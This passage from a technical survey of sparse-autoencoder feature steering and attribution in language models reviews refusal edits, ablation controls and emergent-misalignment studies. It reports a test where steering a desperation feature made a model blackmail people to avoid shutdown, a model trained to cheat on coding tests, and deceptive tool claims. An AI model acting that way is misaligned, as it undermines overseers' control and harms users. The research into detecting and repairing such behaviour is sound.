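| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6 | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.4 | 53.6 | 40.3 | 53.1 |

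Refusals of harmful requests gained the most, rising by 27 points with one feature per layer. The highest-ranked feature out of more than 400,000 had no effect on these refusals. The GSM8K result is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 24 points, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

Much of the improvement on MMLU comes from answering in the right format. Gemma-2-2B often fails to reply with one of the letters A to D. In one run, forcing it to do so raised accuracy from 52.2% to 55.4%, while steering raised it to 56.3%. When Cho and colleagues removed the 11 features related to punctuation and formatting, the other 14 kept 89% of the average gain. This doesn't show that the remaining gain was unrelated to format, because those 14 features could also have made the model more likely to answer with a letter.

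The validation step directly tests top-ranked features one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, 87 of the 155 layer winners (56%) passed: 27 of 31 for HarmBench, 24 for MMLU, 17 for unambiguous BBQ questions, 14 for ambiguous ones, and 5 for MMLU-Pro. In Gemma-2-2B, 7 of 25 passed for BBQ. But any increase in accuracy counted as a pass, so a feature that only changed a few answers at random would pass almost half the time. The HarmBench validation set had only 12 prompts (3% of 400). The pass rates for HarmBench and MMLU still look too high to be chance, but those for BBQ and MMLU-Pro provide no evidence that most of the top-ranked features help. The validation step also didn't compare these features with lower-ranked ones.

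Cho and colleagues varied the strength of the refusal edit in one run with Gemma-2-2B. A strength of 1 is the standard setting.

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

The paper reports that unnecessary refusals remain low, but at the standard steering strength they rose by 19.5 points, while refusals of harmful requests rose by 14 points. The features clearly affect refusal, but they seem to make the model refuse more of everything without making it better at recognising harmful requests.

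Suppression worked much worse. Subtracting the direction of the feature with the strongest negative correlation in each layer reduced accuracy on unambiguous BBQ questions from 75% to 12%. SAE activations can't be negative, so subtracting a feature that is already inactive pushes the model into a state that the feature never produces. A strong negative correlation therefore doesn't by itself make a feature a good target for subtraction.

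Correlation may have worked better here than activation differences did in some other studies because Cho and colleagues measured the features at the tokens they later edited, and because their label depended on what the model did rather than on a property of the text. Other selection methods also improved when they adapted them to use generated tokens. Selecting by mutual information gave 55.0% on MMLU, almost the same as correlation, so the choice of tokens may matter more than the choice of formula.

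### What a successful steering experiment establishes

Steering tests whether an edit of a given strength is enough to produce a behaviour, and that strength is often far outside the feature's natural range. If a steering vector is perpendicular to the residual vector and twice as long, as in Ferrando and colleagues' experiment, the sum is $\sqrt5\approx 2.24$ times as long as the original vector. Normalisation then scales the sum back down, which leaves the original content at 45% of its former strength, while the steering direction makes up 80% of the squared length. If the model now refuses to answer, some later computation responds to this direction when it dominates the activation, but the feature may make little difference at its usual strength.

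The effect can also reverse as steering strength increases. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B where Leo Barnhorst, a player it does not recognize, was born. Without steering, it answered Berlin. At strengths of 200 and 300 it said that it had no access to such information, at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at 800 it got his name wrong. Someone who tested only 500 might have concluded that the feature does not cause refusals.

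A failed steering experiment is also limited evidence, because it may have used the wrong layer, token or strength, or the feature may need another one to be active at the same time. Cho and colleagues' top feature for HarmBench had no effect on its own, while the top features from each layer together raised refusals considerably. This could mean that the features depend on each other, or just that editing one feature at its natural strength is too small a change to have a noticeable effect.

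### What ablation misses

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a unit, and it usually keeps activations closer to their natural range than steering does. Its main weakness is that it underestimates the importance of units that have substitutes, since removing one has no effect while another is still active. This problem is likely to be common in SAEs, which often split a concept among several similar features, so ablating those features as a group is more informative than ablating them one by one.

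The rest of the model can also compensate for an ablation. Normalisation does some of this automatically. If the residual vector is $(3,4)$, dividing by its length gives $(0.6,0.8)$. Ablating the first coordinate leaves $(0,4)$, which normalises to $(0,1)$, so the second coordinate is 25% larger than before. If both coordinates support the same answer, this offsets part of the loss. Later attention heads and MLPs may also write more of a signal when an earlier component stops providing it.

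Ablating highly ranked neurons may also have no effect because later layers write the signal anyway. Galeone and colleagues ablated the 500 neurons at layer 15 that best separated fake from real entities, and saw no change in behaviour. In their measurements, layers 18 to 25 each added about 5 to 7 units to a final gap of about 50 between fake and real entities along their detection direction. Most of the signal therefore entered the residual stream after the layer they edited. The failed ablation does not show that the signal is unused, because it may have removed little of it.

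Weight orthogonalisation, which Ferrando and colleagues used, avoids this particular problem. For a feature direction $d$ of length 1, it replaces every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with

$$W'=W-W\,d\,d^{\top},$$

where each row of $W$ is a vector that the matrix can write. No layer can then write anything along $d$. With the unknown-entity direction removed in this way, Gemma 2 2B refused much less often. Together with the steering result, this is good evidence that the model uses the direction when it refuses, and it does not depend on an unnaturally large dose. The edit may be broader than intended, though. Other features' decoder directions usually have some component along $d$, and the model loses that too.

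### Edits that work through an unused pathway

A direction can pass both tests even if the model never normally uses it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how this happens with activation patching. A direction can appear to control the behaviour if it combines two parts of the activation: one that tracks the behaviour but has no effect on the output, and a dormant one that affects the output but normally doesn't vary with the behaviour.

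For example, extend Guo and colleagues' two-coordinate case with a dormant third coordinate. On prompts with the behaviour the activation is $(1,1,0)$, and on prompts without it $(0,0,0)$. The output is $F(x)=x_2+x_3$, so the model normally relies on $x_2$ alone. Now take the direction

$$v=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(1,0,1).$$

The dot product $v\cdot x$ is $1/\sqrt2$ with the behaviour and 0 without it, so $v$ discriminates perfectly. Patching its value from a prompt with the behaviour into one without it gives

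$$x'=(0,0,0)+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,v=\left(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12\right),$$

and the output rises from 0 to ½. Ablating $v$ on a prompt with the behaviour gives $(\tfrac12,1,-\tfrac12)$, and the output falls from 1 to ½. The experiments suggest that $v$ is both sufficient and necessary for half of the behaviour, but $v$ has no component along $x_2$, the only coordinate that matters in normal runs.

One check is to split the direction into the part that varies with the behaviour in ordinary data and the part that doesn't, then edit each separately. In this example, the whole effect comes from editing the second part, $x_3$, while editing the first, $x_1$, has no effect. In a real model this split is only approximate, because hardly any direction is completely constant.

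Someone who only wants to change the behaviour can still use $v$, though an edit that relies on an unusual state may work less reliably on new prompts. But $v$ would mislead anyone who wants to monitor the behaviour or understand how the model produces it.

### Controls

A large enough push in almost any direction changes a model's output, so the effect of a feature means little without a comparison. The simplest control is to add random directions of the same length at the same layer and tokens. Galeone and colleagues compared a direction that stops Gemma from putting code formatting around its answers with 100 random directions, none of which had that effect. If the chosen direction were no different from the random ones, the probability that it would be the only success among the 101 would be at most about 1%. Ferrando and colleagues used ten random features, which raises this limit to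 9%, though a large difference in effect size can make the result more convincing.

Uniformly random directions are an easy control to beat, because a random vector in 2,304 dimensions has almost no overlap with any direction the model uses. Random SAE features are a stricter control, particularly if they are active on the same prompts and about as strongly as the chosen feature. Ferrando and colleagues used random SAE features for comparison when they measured attention to the names. The top unknown-entity feature reduced attention significantly more than 9 of 10 random features in Gemma 2 2B and all 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 1 of 10 in Gemma 2 9B. The second-ranked feature in the 9B model beat 9 of 10.

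A control edit also has to be the same size as the edit it is compared with. When Cho and colleagues replaced their selected features with random ones, accuracy on MMLU fell from 52% to 6%, or to 29% if they forced the model to answer with a letter. They take this to confirm that selection by correlation is essential. But most SAE features are almost always inactive, so random features at their average activations should have changed very little. The collapse to near chance suggests that the random edit was much larger than the selected one, in which case the control mainly shows that large edits harm performance.

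The other control, which uses shuffled labels, is also puzzling because the reported correlations are smaller than chance should produce. Chance correlations over 4,000 answers have a standard deviation of about 0.016, so the best of 16,000 unrelated features should reach about 0.06. The paper reports a weak correlation of 0.038 in one layer and none in any other.

Dose curves help separate a specific effect from general damage. A specific edit should begin to change the target behaviour at a strength that leaves other abilities intact. Cho and colleagues' edit, for example, changed refusal at a strength that left MMLU accuracy intact. Reporting the same curve for random features would show whether the chosen feature works at a lower strength than they do or just breaks the model in a different way.

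Fluency matters because incoherent text can count as success. Arad and colleagues count promoted tokens, so a response of only "hair" repeated 20 times would get the maximum score. They therefore excluded very high counts and measured perplexity. A toxicity classifier may also rate nonsense as harmless. Liu and colleagues report fluency alongside the success rate for this reason. On the sentiment task in Llama-2-7B, steering with DiffMean lowered fluency from 4.43 to 3.98, while SpARE lowered it only to 4.26 and had a higher success rate.

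## Gradient attribution and downstream connections as selection scores

Discrimination scores shortlist features by their activations alone. Other scores draw on the model's own computation. Attribution uses the gradient to estimate the effect of ablating each feature, for all features at once. A newer approach scores each feature by the later features it influences.

### The attribution formula

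Let $L$ be the model's loss on a completion, which is the negative log-probability of its tokens. At some token a feature has activation $s$, and mean-ablation would set it to a baseline $\bar s$, its average over many prompts. The exact effect of the ablation is $L(\bar s)-L(s)$. A first-order Taylor expansion around the current activation gives

$$L(\bar s)\approx L(s)+g\,(\bar s-s),\qquad g=v\cdot\nabla L ,$$

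where $v$ is the decoder direction and $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual vector. The predicted rise in loss is therefore

$$L(\bar s)-L(s)\approx -g\,(s-\bar s).$$

Suppose the gradient is −0.2, the activation is 3 and the baseline is 0.5. The predicted rise in the loss from ablating the feature is $-(-0.2)\times(3-0.5)=0.5$. The gradient is negative because more of this feature makes the completion more likely, so ablating it should make the completion less likely. A rise of 0.5 multiplies the completion's probability by $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$.

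The table compares this feature with two others.

| Feature | Gradient | Activation | Baseline | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active, with a gradient | −0.2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Active, without a gradient | 0 | 30 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inactive, with a gradient | −2 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

Only attribution ranks the first feature highest. Ranking by activation alone would put the second feature first, although a small change to it has no effect on the completion. Ranking by the size of the gradient would put the third feature first. That feature could make the completion much more likely if it were active, but it isn't contributing now. Mean-ablation would activate it slightly, which is why the predicted change is negative.

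This version of the formula comes from Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, who used it at OpenAI to look for features behind misaligned completions. They replace the SAE's activation with the dot product of the residual vector and the decoder direction. This dot product can be nonzero for an inactive feature, because other features' directions overlap with its own. They average the score over tokens and subtract the score for another completion of the same prompt that lacks the behaviour. A feature that makes both completions more likely, for instance by keeping the grammar correct, should largely cancel out.

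### Different edits call for different scores

Ablating a feature is a larger edit when the feature is more active, whereas steering adds a fixed amount $c$, so the first-order effect of steering on the loss is $c\,g$. The gradient $g$ alone is therefore the right score for small steering edits. Dupre la Tour and Mossing similarly say that the gradient is best for finding features that could produce a completion, and attribution is best for finding those that did.

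However, steering edits are rarely small. In an image model, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) steered a feature of the token that summarises the image by adding features of individual image patches. Patch features chosen by gradient alone had a larger effect at low strengths than those chosen by both gradient and activation, but their effect levelled off sooner. The gradient-only method often chose features that were largely absent from the image.

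Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, compared gradient times activation with activation alone as scores for ranking SAE features. They gave Gemma 2 9B questions about short passages and kept the ones it answered correctly. For each question, they ranked the features of a layer 9 SAE by one of the two scores and zeroed the highest-ranked ones. In a second experiment, they replaced these features with the top features for a different question about the same passage and checked whether the model then gave the other question's answer.

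| Features edited | Still correct after zeroing: activation | Still correct after zeroing: gradient × activation | Gave the other answer: activation | Gave the other answer: gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% | 1.0% | 3.6% |

The gradient clearly helped find features that the answer depended on. It helped much less with steering, which produced the other answer at most 8% of the time. The comparison also gives the gradient an advantage, because only the gradient score used the answer. Average activation is not a discrimination score, since it would rank highly a feature that is strongly active on all text, which an activation difference would remove.

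*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) compared gradient times activation with correlation, a discrimination score. The gradient came from a linear probe that detected a concept in the model's final layer. At similar strengths, steering with features chosen by the gradient score generally moved the probe's output much more than steering with features chosen by correlation, but was slightly less selective. The larger effect is unsurprising, since the gradient score was designed to find features that move that probe's output.

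### Predictions for small edits and single ablations

Guo and colleagues, whose theorem explains how a probe and an attribution can disagree, also measured the size of that disagreement in practice. They used 8,828 short prompts from eleven tasks, including capitals, antonyms and addition, and one SAE for each of four models. They chose features on 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. They chose most of the features with an importance score called FDFI, which uses only activations and outputs and is designed to account for correlations between features.

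The table shows the median size of the attribution relative to the probe coefficient for steering, followed by the results for zero-ablating one feature at a time. The errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability within a task.

| Model | Attribution / probe coefficient | Correct sign: attribution | Correct sign: probe | Mean error: attribution | Mean error: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
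| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

A noisy probe coefficient can be large by chance, so Guo and colleagues simulated what noise alone would produce if the true coefficient equalled the attribution. The median ratio would then have been between 7% and 23%, depending on the model. None of the 20,000 simulations for any model gave a median as low as the observed one. The evidence is weaker for individual features, since only 227 of the 756 feature-task pairs showed a statistically significant gap.

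The probe's sign accuracy looks worse than guessing mainly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive at the last token. The attribution also had the advantage of using the gradient from the same prompt as the ablation. It predicted the direction of an effect well, but not always its size. The correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama, but only 0.60 and 0.57 for the two Gemma models.

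To test steering, Guo and colleagues took the ten features with the largest probe coefficients for each task and moved the residual vector by a quarter of a standard deviation along each. The attribution had the right sign for all 380 feature-task pairs, and the median ratio of actual effect to attribution was between 1.000 and 1.001. The probe coefficients typically overestimated the effect by a factor of 130 to 400. The test is weak evidence about practical steering, though, because the steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and a gradient should predict the effect of such a small step almost perfectly.

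Guo and colleagues planned these three analyses before computing the outcomes. They added the tests of larger edits and of feature selection after seeing the aggregate results, so those tests are more exploratory.

### Predictions for larger edits

For the FDFI features, Guo and colleagues also added one, two and five times the feature's maximum observed activation. At one times the maximum, the attribution had the right sign for about 95% to 98% of the pairs, and the error exceeded half the attribution for 4% to 24% of them, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, the error exceeded half the attribution for 65% to 74% of the pairs. The attribution was still more accurate than the probe coefficient for at least 95% of the pairs, but this was easy to achieve given how far off the coefficients were.

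The rankings also got worse. Guo and colleagues counted how often the feature with the largest steering effect per unit of displacement ranked first under each score, across the 28 combinations of model and task with at least two FDFI features.

| Steering strength | Attribution | Probe coefficient | FDFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| Maximum activation | 16 | 1 | 3 |
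| Five times the maximum | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Random choice would be correct in about 3.3 of 28 cases. Attribution is therefore much better than chance for edits within the feature's natural range, but hardly better at five times its maximum activation. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge edit used ten times the maximum. A researcher planning such an edit can use attribution to shortlist features, but would need to test them at the intended strength.

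### Choosing whole sets of features

Guo and colleagues also used six scores to choose sets of up to ten features per task. They ablated each set on prompts not used to choose it, except that FDFI kept its original selection. The activation difference compared prompts in the top and bottom thirds by the log-probability of the right answer. The rank test, which is closely related to AUROC, used the same two groups. The table shows the average absolute change in the answer's log-probability, in standard deviations.

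| Selection score | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
| FDFI | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Activation difference | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Rank test | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Probe coefficient | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Attribution beat correlation, the rank test and the probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. It beat the activation difference in 24 and FDFI in 23. But in Gemma-2-2B, the features chosen by FDFI had a clearly larger average effect than those chosen by attribution, and the activation difference did equally well. Across all models, attribution's advantage over FDFI was 0.49, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 1.44 when the resampling included tasks. Its advantage over the activation difference was no longer significant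 after correcting for five comparisons.

Attribution probably leads partly because its feature sets were chosen to maximise the absolute value of the summed predicted effects, which favours features that push the answer's probability in the same direction. The other scores ranked features by magnitude, so their sets could mix features that raise this probability with features that lower it, and the effects would partly cancel. Top-k steering usually avoids this by giving the two kinds of feature opposite signs. The comparison would be fairer if every list were first sorted by sign.

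The activation difference may have outperformed the rank test because it favours features with large activations, and removing a very active feature is a larger edit. Attribution still outperformed correlation, the rank test and the probe coefficient after Guo and colleagues divided the effects by the size of the edit.

The highlighted example is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule that picked it required attribution to have beaten FDFI on the task. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first raised this to 0.353, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient predicted both changes well.

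### Saturation and integrated gradients

Attribution can greatly underestimate a feature's effect when the output has levelled off. Suppose the probability of a refusal is $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is a feature's activation, and $s=6$. The probability is 0.998 and the slope is only 0.0025, so attribution predicts that zeroing the feature will lower the probability by $6\times0.0025\approx0.015$. Zeroing it actually lowers the probability to $\sigma(0)=0.5$, a drop of 0.498. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that a gradient near zero makes the score small however much the activation matters.

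The remedy is to use gradients from the whole path between the original and edited activations. For an edit $\Delta$ and output $F$,

$$F(x+\Delta)-F(x)=\int_0^1\Delta\cdot\nabla F(x+t\Delta)\,dt .$$

This is exact for any smooth $F$. *Integrated gradients* approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at a few points. In the refusal example, the slopes at $s=5$, 3 and 1 are 0.007, 0.045 and 0.197. Their average times 6 is 0.497, almost exactly the true drop.

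The choice of integration path matters if features can substitute for each other. Suppose the probability of a refusal is $\sigma(s_1+s_2)$ and both activations are 6. Zeroing only one lowers the probability by about 0.002, and integrating along that edit gives the same answer. Zeroing both lowers it by 0.5. If the path reduces both features together, each gets a score of 0.25, which greatly overestimates the effect of ablating one alone but shows that the pair matters. The variant described in *Beyond Patching* (2026) changes everything together, because it moves the input embeddings gradually from one prompt to another.

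Following a separate path for each unit is expensive. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimated that ten-step integrated gradients for every attention head would take about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion parameters or more. They propose a second-order correction instead,

$$F(x+\Delta)-F(x)\approx\Delta\cdot\nabla F(x)+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\,\Delta ,$$

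where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Computing $H\Delta$ takes one more backward pass, without ever building the matrix. They also split the edit into several steps and apply the correction at each. The table gives the average error for the five heads or other components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The indirect-object task asks which of two people named in a sentence received something.

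| Model and task | Attribution | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too expensive |

A single corrected step can increase the error, as it did for Pythia. The large errors that remained for Pythia and Gemma are also surprising, since integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. For Pythia, the error was still about 18% with 35 steps. Something other than saturation probably contributes, perhaps a mismatch between the edit that was estimated and the one that was measured.

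A second-order term that is large relative to the attribution suggests that the attribution may be inaccurate. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution, and its second-order term was 1.3 times as large as its attribution. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, correcting only the components with a relatively large second-order term achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the compute.

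Exact ablations of a small sample can also improve attribution estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution tends to err in the same direction for many components on the same prompt. They measured some components exactly and shifted the other estimates by the sample's median error. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to measure the highest-ranked neurons exactly.

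Both studies mainly tested attention heads and neurons. SAE features may behave differently, and there are far more of them.

### Choosing the output to differentiate

Attribution requires a numerical output that varies smoothly with the activations, such as the log-probability of the answer to a factual question. A judge's verdict that a response is sycophantic doesn't qualify, because the model first has to sample the response's tokens and the gradient cannot pass through sampling. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead use the probability of a particular sycophantic or misaligned completion. The score then also reflects that completion's wording and topic, so they average over many pairs of completions. They recommend using completions sampled from the model, since the aim is to find out what caused them.

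Another option is to measure how much an edit changes the model's whole next-token distribution. *Beyond Patching* describes a version that uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This requires no target answer, but it cannot distinguish a change in the behaviour from any other change. It also requires integrated gradients, because the divergence is at its minimum of zero in the unedited run, where the gradient is therefore zero for every feature.

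The target also affects whether averaging over prompts makes sense. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated each feature on up to 64 prompts and compared the resulting changes in the logits of all tokens. The features came from three kinds of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Ablation changed the logits in a consistent direction for only 3 of the 239 features from tasks in which the model had to copy a word, apply a rule from the prompt or translate. Of the features involved in recalling which country a city is in, 10,632 had enough data, and 25 of those had a consistent direction, though many more had effects that varied within a few dimensions.

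The inconsistent features could still be important. One of the tasks assigned arbitrary labels to pairs of words, and Hoang and colleagues selected the features that were active on at least 90% of its prompts. Ablating all nine such features in one SAE reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while ablating random sets of features with similar activity left it at 94%. Choosing features by activation alone therefore worked well here, at least for the set as a whole.

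This makes sense if the features help copy whichever label the prompt calls for. Ablating them would then lower the logit of a different token depending on the prompt. Attribution for the correct answer could be high on every prompt, while attribution for any particular word would be near zero on most. Such a feature may be a good target for disrupting the task, but steering it would not reliably produce a chosen word.

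### Downstream connections

Two features can have similar activations and still affect different parts of the later computation. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, give an example from their work at Anthropic. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the outputs of MLPs instead of the residual stream. When they asked a model for the colour of grass, two middle-layer features fired on the same token. Both responded to text about green and had decoder directions that promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

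To tell them apart, Goel and colleagues looked at the later features that each one promotes or suppresses. They used the model's weights to measure how strongly one feature's output feeds into another, then adjusted for how often the two are active together. Without that adjustment, a strong connection between two features that never fire on the same text would rank highly. The feature that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The other was connected mostly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and it is also causal, but for a different output. When they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

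They then built ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that feature. The normalised rank is 0 if the correct feature comes first and 1 if it comes last, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
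|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it promotes directly | 0.446 |
| Activating text, plus downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Using activating text alone was barely better than guessing, partly because the groups were designed to contain features that looked alike. Adding the tokens a feature promotes, which Arad and colleagues' output score also uses, hardly helped. Adding downstream features helped more, but the result is still far from zero. In a group of four, a fall from 0.457 to 0.355 moves the correct feature from an average position of 2.4 to 2.1. With only ten groups, the whole improvement could come from the correct feature moving up one place in three of them. Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

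Unlike attribution, a feature's downstream connections don't depend on a particular prompt or target output, so researchers can use them to guess what the feature might control before choosing a test. Attribution on the grass prompt might have separated the two green features just as well, but the ten-group test did not include attribution.

Goel and colleagues also tried the method on features related to desperation. In a test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 is informed that it will be shut down and has material it could use for blackmail. It normally identifies the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the candidate features had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for discussing it. Steering with that feature made the model use blackmail, and steering with the others did not.

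## Case studies of features that changed in misaligned models

In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned on bad examples in one narrow area also starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. For example, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that had learned to give incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

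Models misaligned by fine-tuning are convenient for testing discrimination scores because researchers can run the original and fine-tuned versions on the same prompts and rank features by how much their activations changed. Using the same prompts keeps differences in topic or wording from distorting the ranking.

### Steering the 1,000 features that rose most

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, ran this test at OpenAI. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version before chat training. They applied it to nine misaligned models, one fine-tuned on insecure code and eight on obviously incorrect advice about subjects such as health and law. Using 44 prompts that can elicit misaligned answers, they measured how much each feature's activation changed from the original model to each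 fine-tuned one, then averaged the change over the nine. A feature's number is its rank by this average, so #1 rose the most.

They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features by adding the feature's decoder direction at every token, scaled to 0.4 times the typical length of the residual vector. Ferrando and colleagues' refusal edit was about five times as strong. A grader based on GPT-4o scored the answers. For each of the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they then tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and used the highest one that kept incoherent answers to at most 10%. Their final list contains the ten strongest features.

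The strongest was #10, which they call the "toxic persona" feature. It fires on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation separated such prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96.

Steering towards this feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. When offered one wish, it asked for control over the life and death of all people. At steering strengths high enough to cause misalignment, answers were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly. Steering the fine-tuned models away from the feature reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI, this removed almost all the misalignment caused by insecure code, but not the misalignment caused by bad legal advice.

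The other nine features could also steer in both directions. Six have some connection to sarcasm and three to fiction or narrative. The table includes a second ranking, for which Wang and colleagues measured the same models on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset instead of the 44 prompts.

| Feature | Rank on the 44 prompts | Rank on fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
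| Satirical or sarcastic tone | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcastic fictional characters | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Fictional conflict | 274 | below 1,000 |
| Opposite of common sense | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

None of the nine features whose activation rose more than the toxic persona feature's made the final list. Editing only the top ten features by activation difference would therefore have included just one of the ten strongest. The choice of prompts also matters, since a shortlist of 1,000 based on the fine-tuning data would have missed two of the ten strongest.

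The list has ten features, but the other 30 in the second round presumably had some effect too. More features may have dropped out in the first round because 0.4 was the wrong strength for them.

A ranking should work better here than when it compares two sets of texts. When Wang and colleagues steered the original model with the toxic persona feature, the model's loss fell on all the incorrect-advice fine-tuning datasets and rose on almost all the correct-advice ones. Training on bad advice therefore directly favours activating this feature, so its activation rises partly because of its effect on the output. But fine-tuning can also change features unrelated to misalignment, such as those for the format or subject of the training data.

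The toxic persona feature can become more active in a model without explaining all of its bad behaviour. When researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests, the resulting model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, but the feature was more active than in a model that hadn't learned to cheat. The cheating model also more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have. Steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature did not increase this kind of deception, but steering with a feature for characters lying to each other did. That feature came from the top 100 by activation on prompts about deception and related behaviours, so ranking by activation helped to find it.

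### The features that fell most

Fine-tuning on bad advice also makes some features less active. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Dupre la Tour (2025) took the 1,000 features whose activations fell most and steered the misaligned models towards each one, again at a strength of 0.4. The feature whose activation fell most, #−1, also restored aligned behaviour best. Steering towards it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model, whereas the other effective features increased incoherence.

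Dupre la Tour calls #−1 the "assistant persona" feature. It fires most strongly on the last token before the assistant's response, and steering towards it produces clear, neutral, practical advice. Many of the other effective features relate to advice or answering questions.

This is the best result for ranking by activation difference in any of these studies, since the top-ranked feature was the most effective of the 1,000 tested. The other nine of the ten most effective features ranked 66, 75, 135, 249, 278, 348, 505, 860 and 950. The next table shows how many of the ten most effective features in each direction a shorter list would have included.

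| Length of the shortlist | Ten strongest misaligning features | Ten strongest re-aligning features | Expected if order within the 1,000 didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 250 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Higher-ranked features do seem more likely to be effective. If order within the 1,000 didn't matter, four or more of the ten misaligning features would land in the top 100 only about 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker for the re-aligning features, because three or more of them would land there about 7% of the time.

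The same numbers are a strong argument against editing the top few features without testing them. A shortlist of 1,000 features may also be too small, since two of the best re-aligning features ranked close to the cutoff and there are probably others like them below it.

The re-aligning features also differed from the misaligned persona features when steered in the opposite direction. Steering the original model away from the re-aligning features often had little effect, even though steering misaligned models towards them worked well. Dupre la Tour concludes that these features protect against misalignment, while the misaligned persona features actively cause it. The original model may instead have several features that each maintain the assistant's behaviour, so suppressing one leaves the others in place. Either way, testing only whether features cause misalignment in the original model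 would have missed many that can repair it.

### Attribution difference against activation difference

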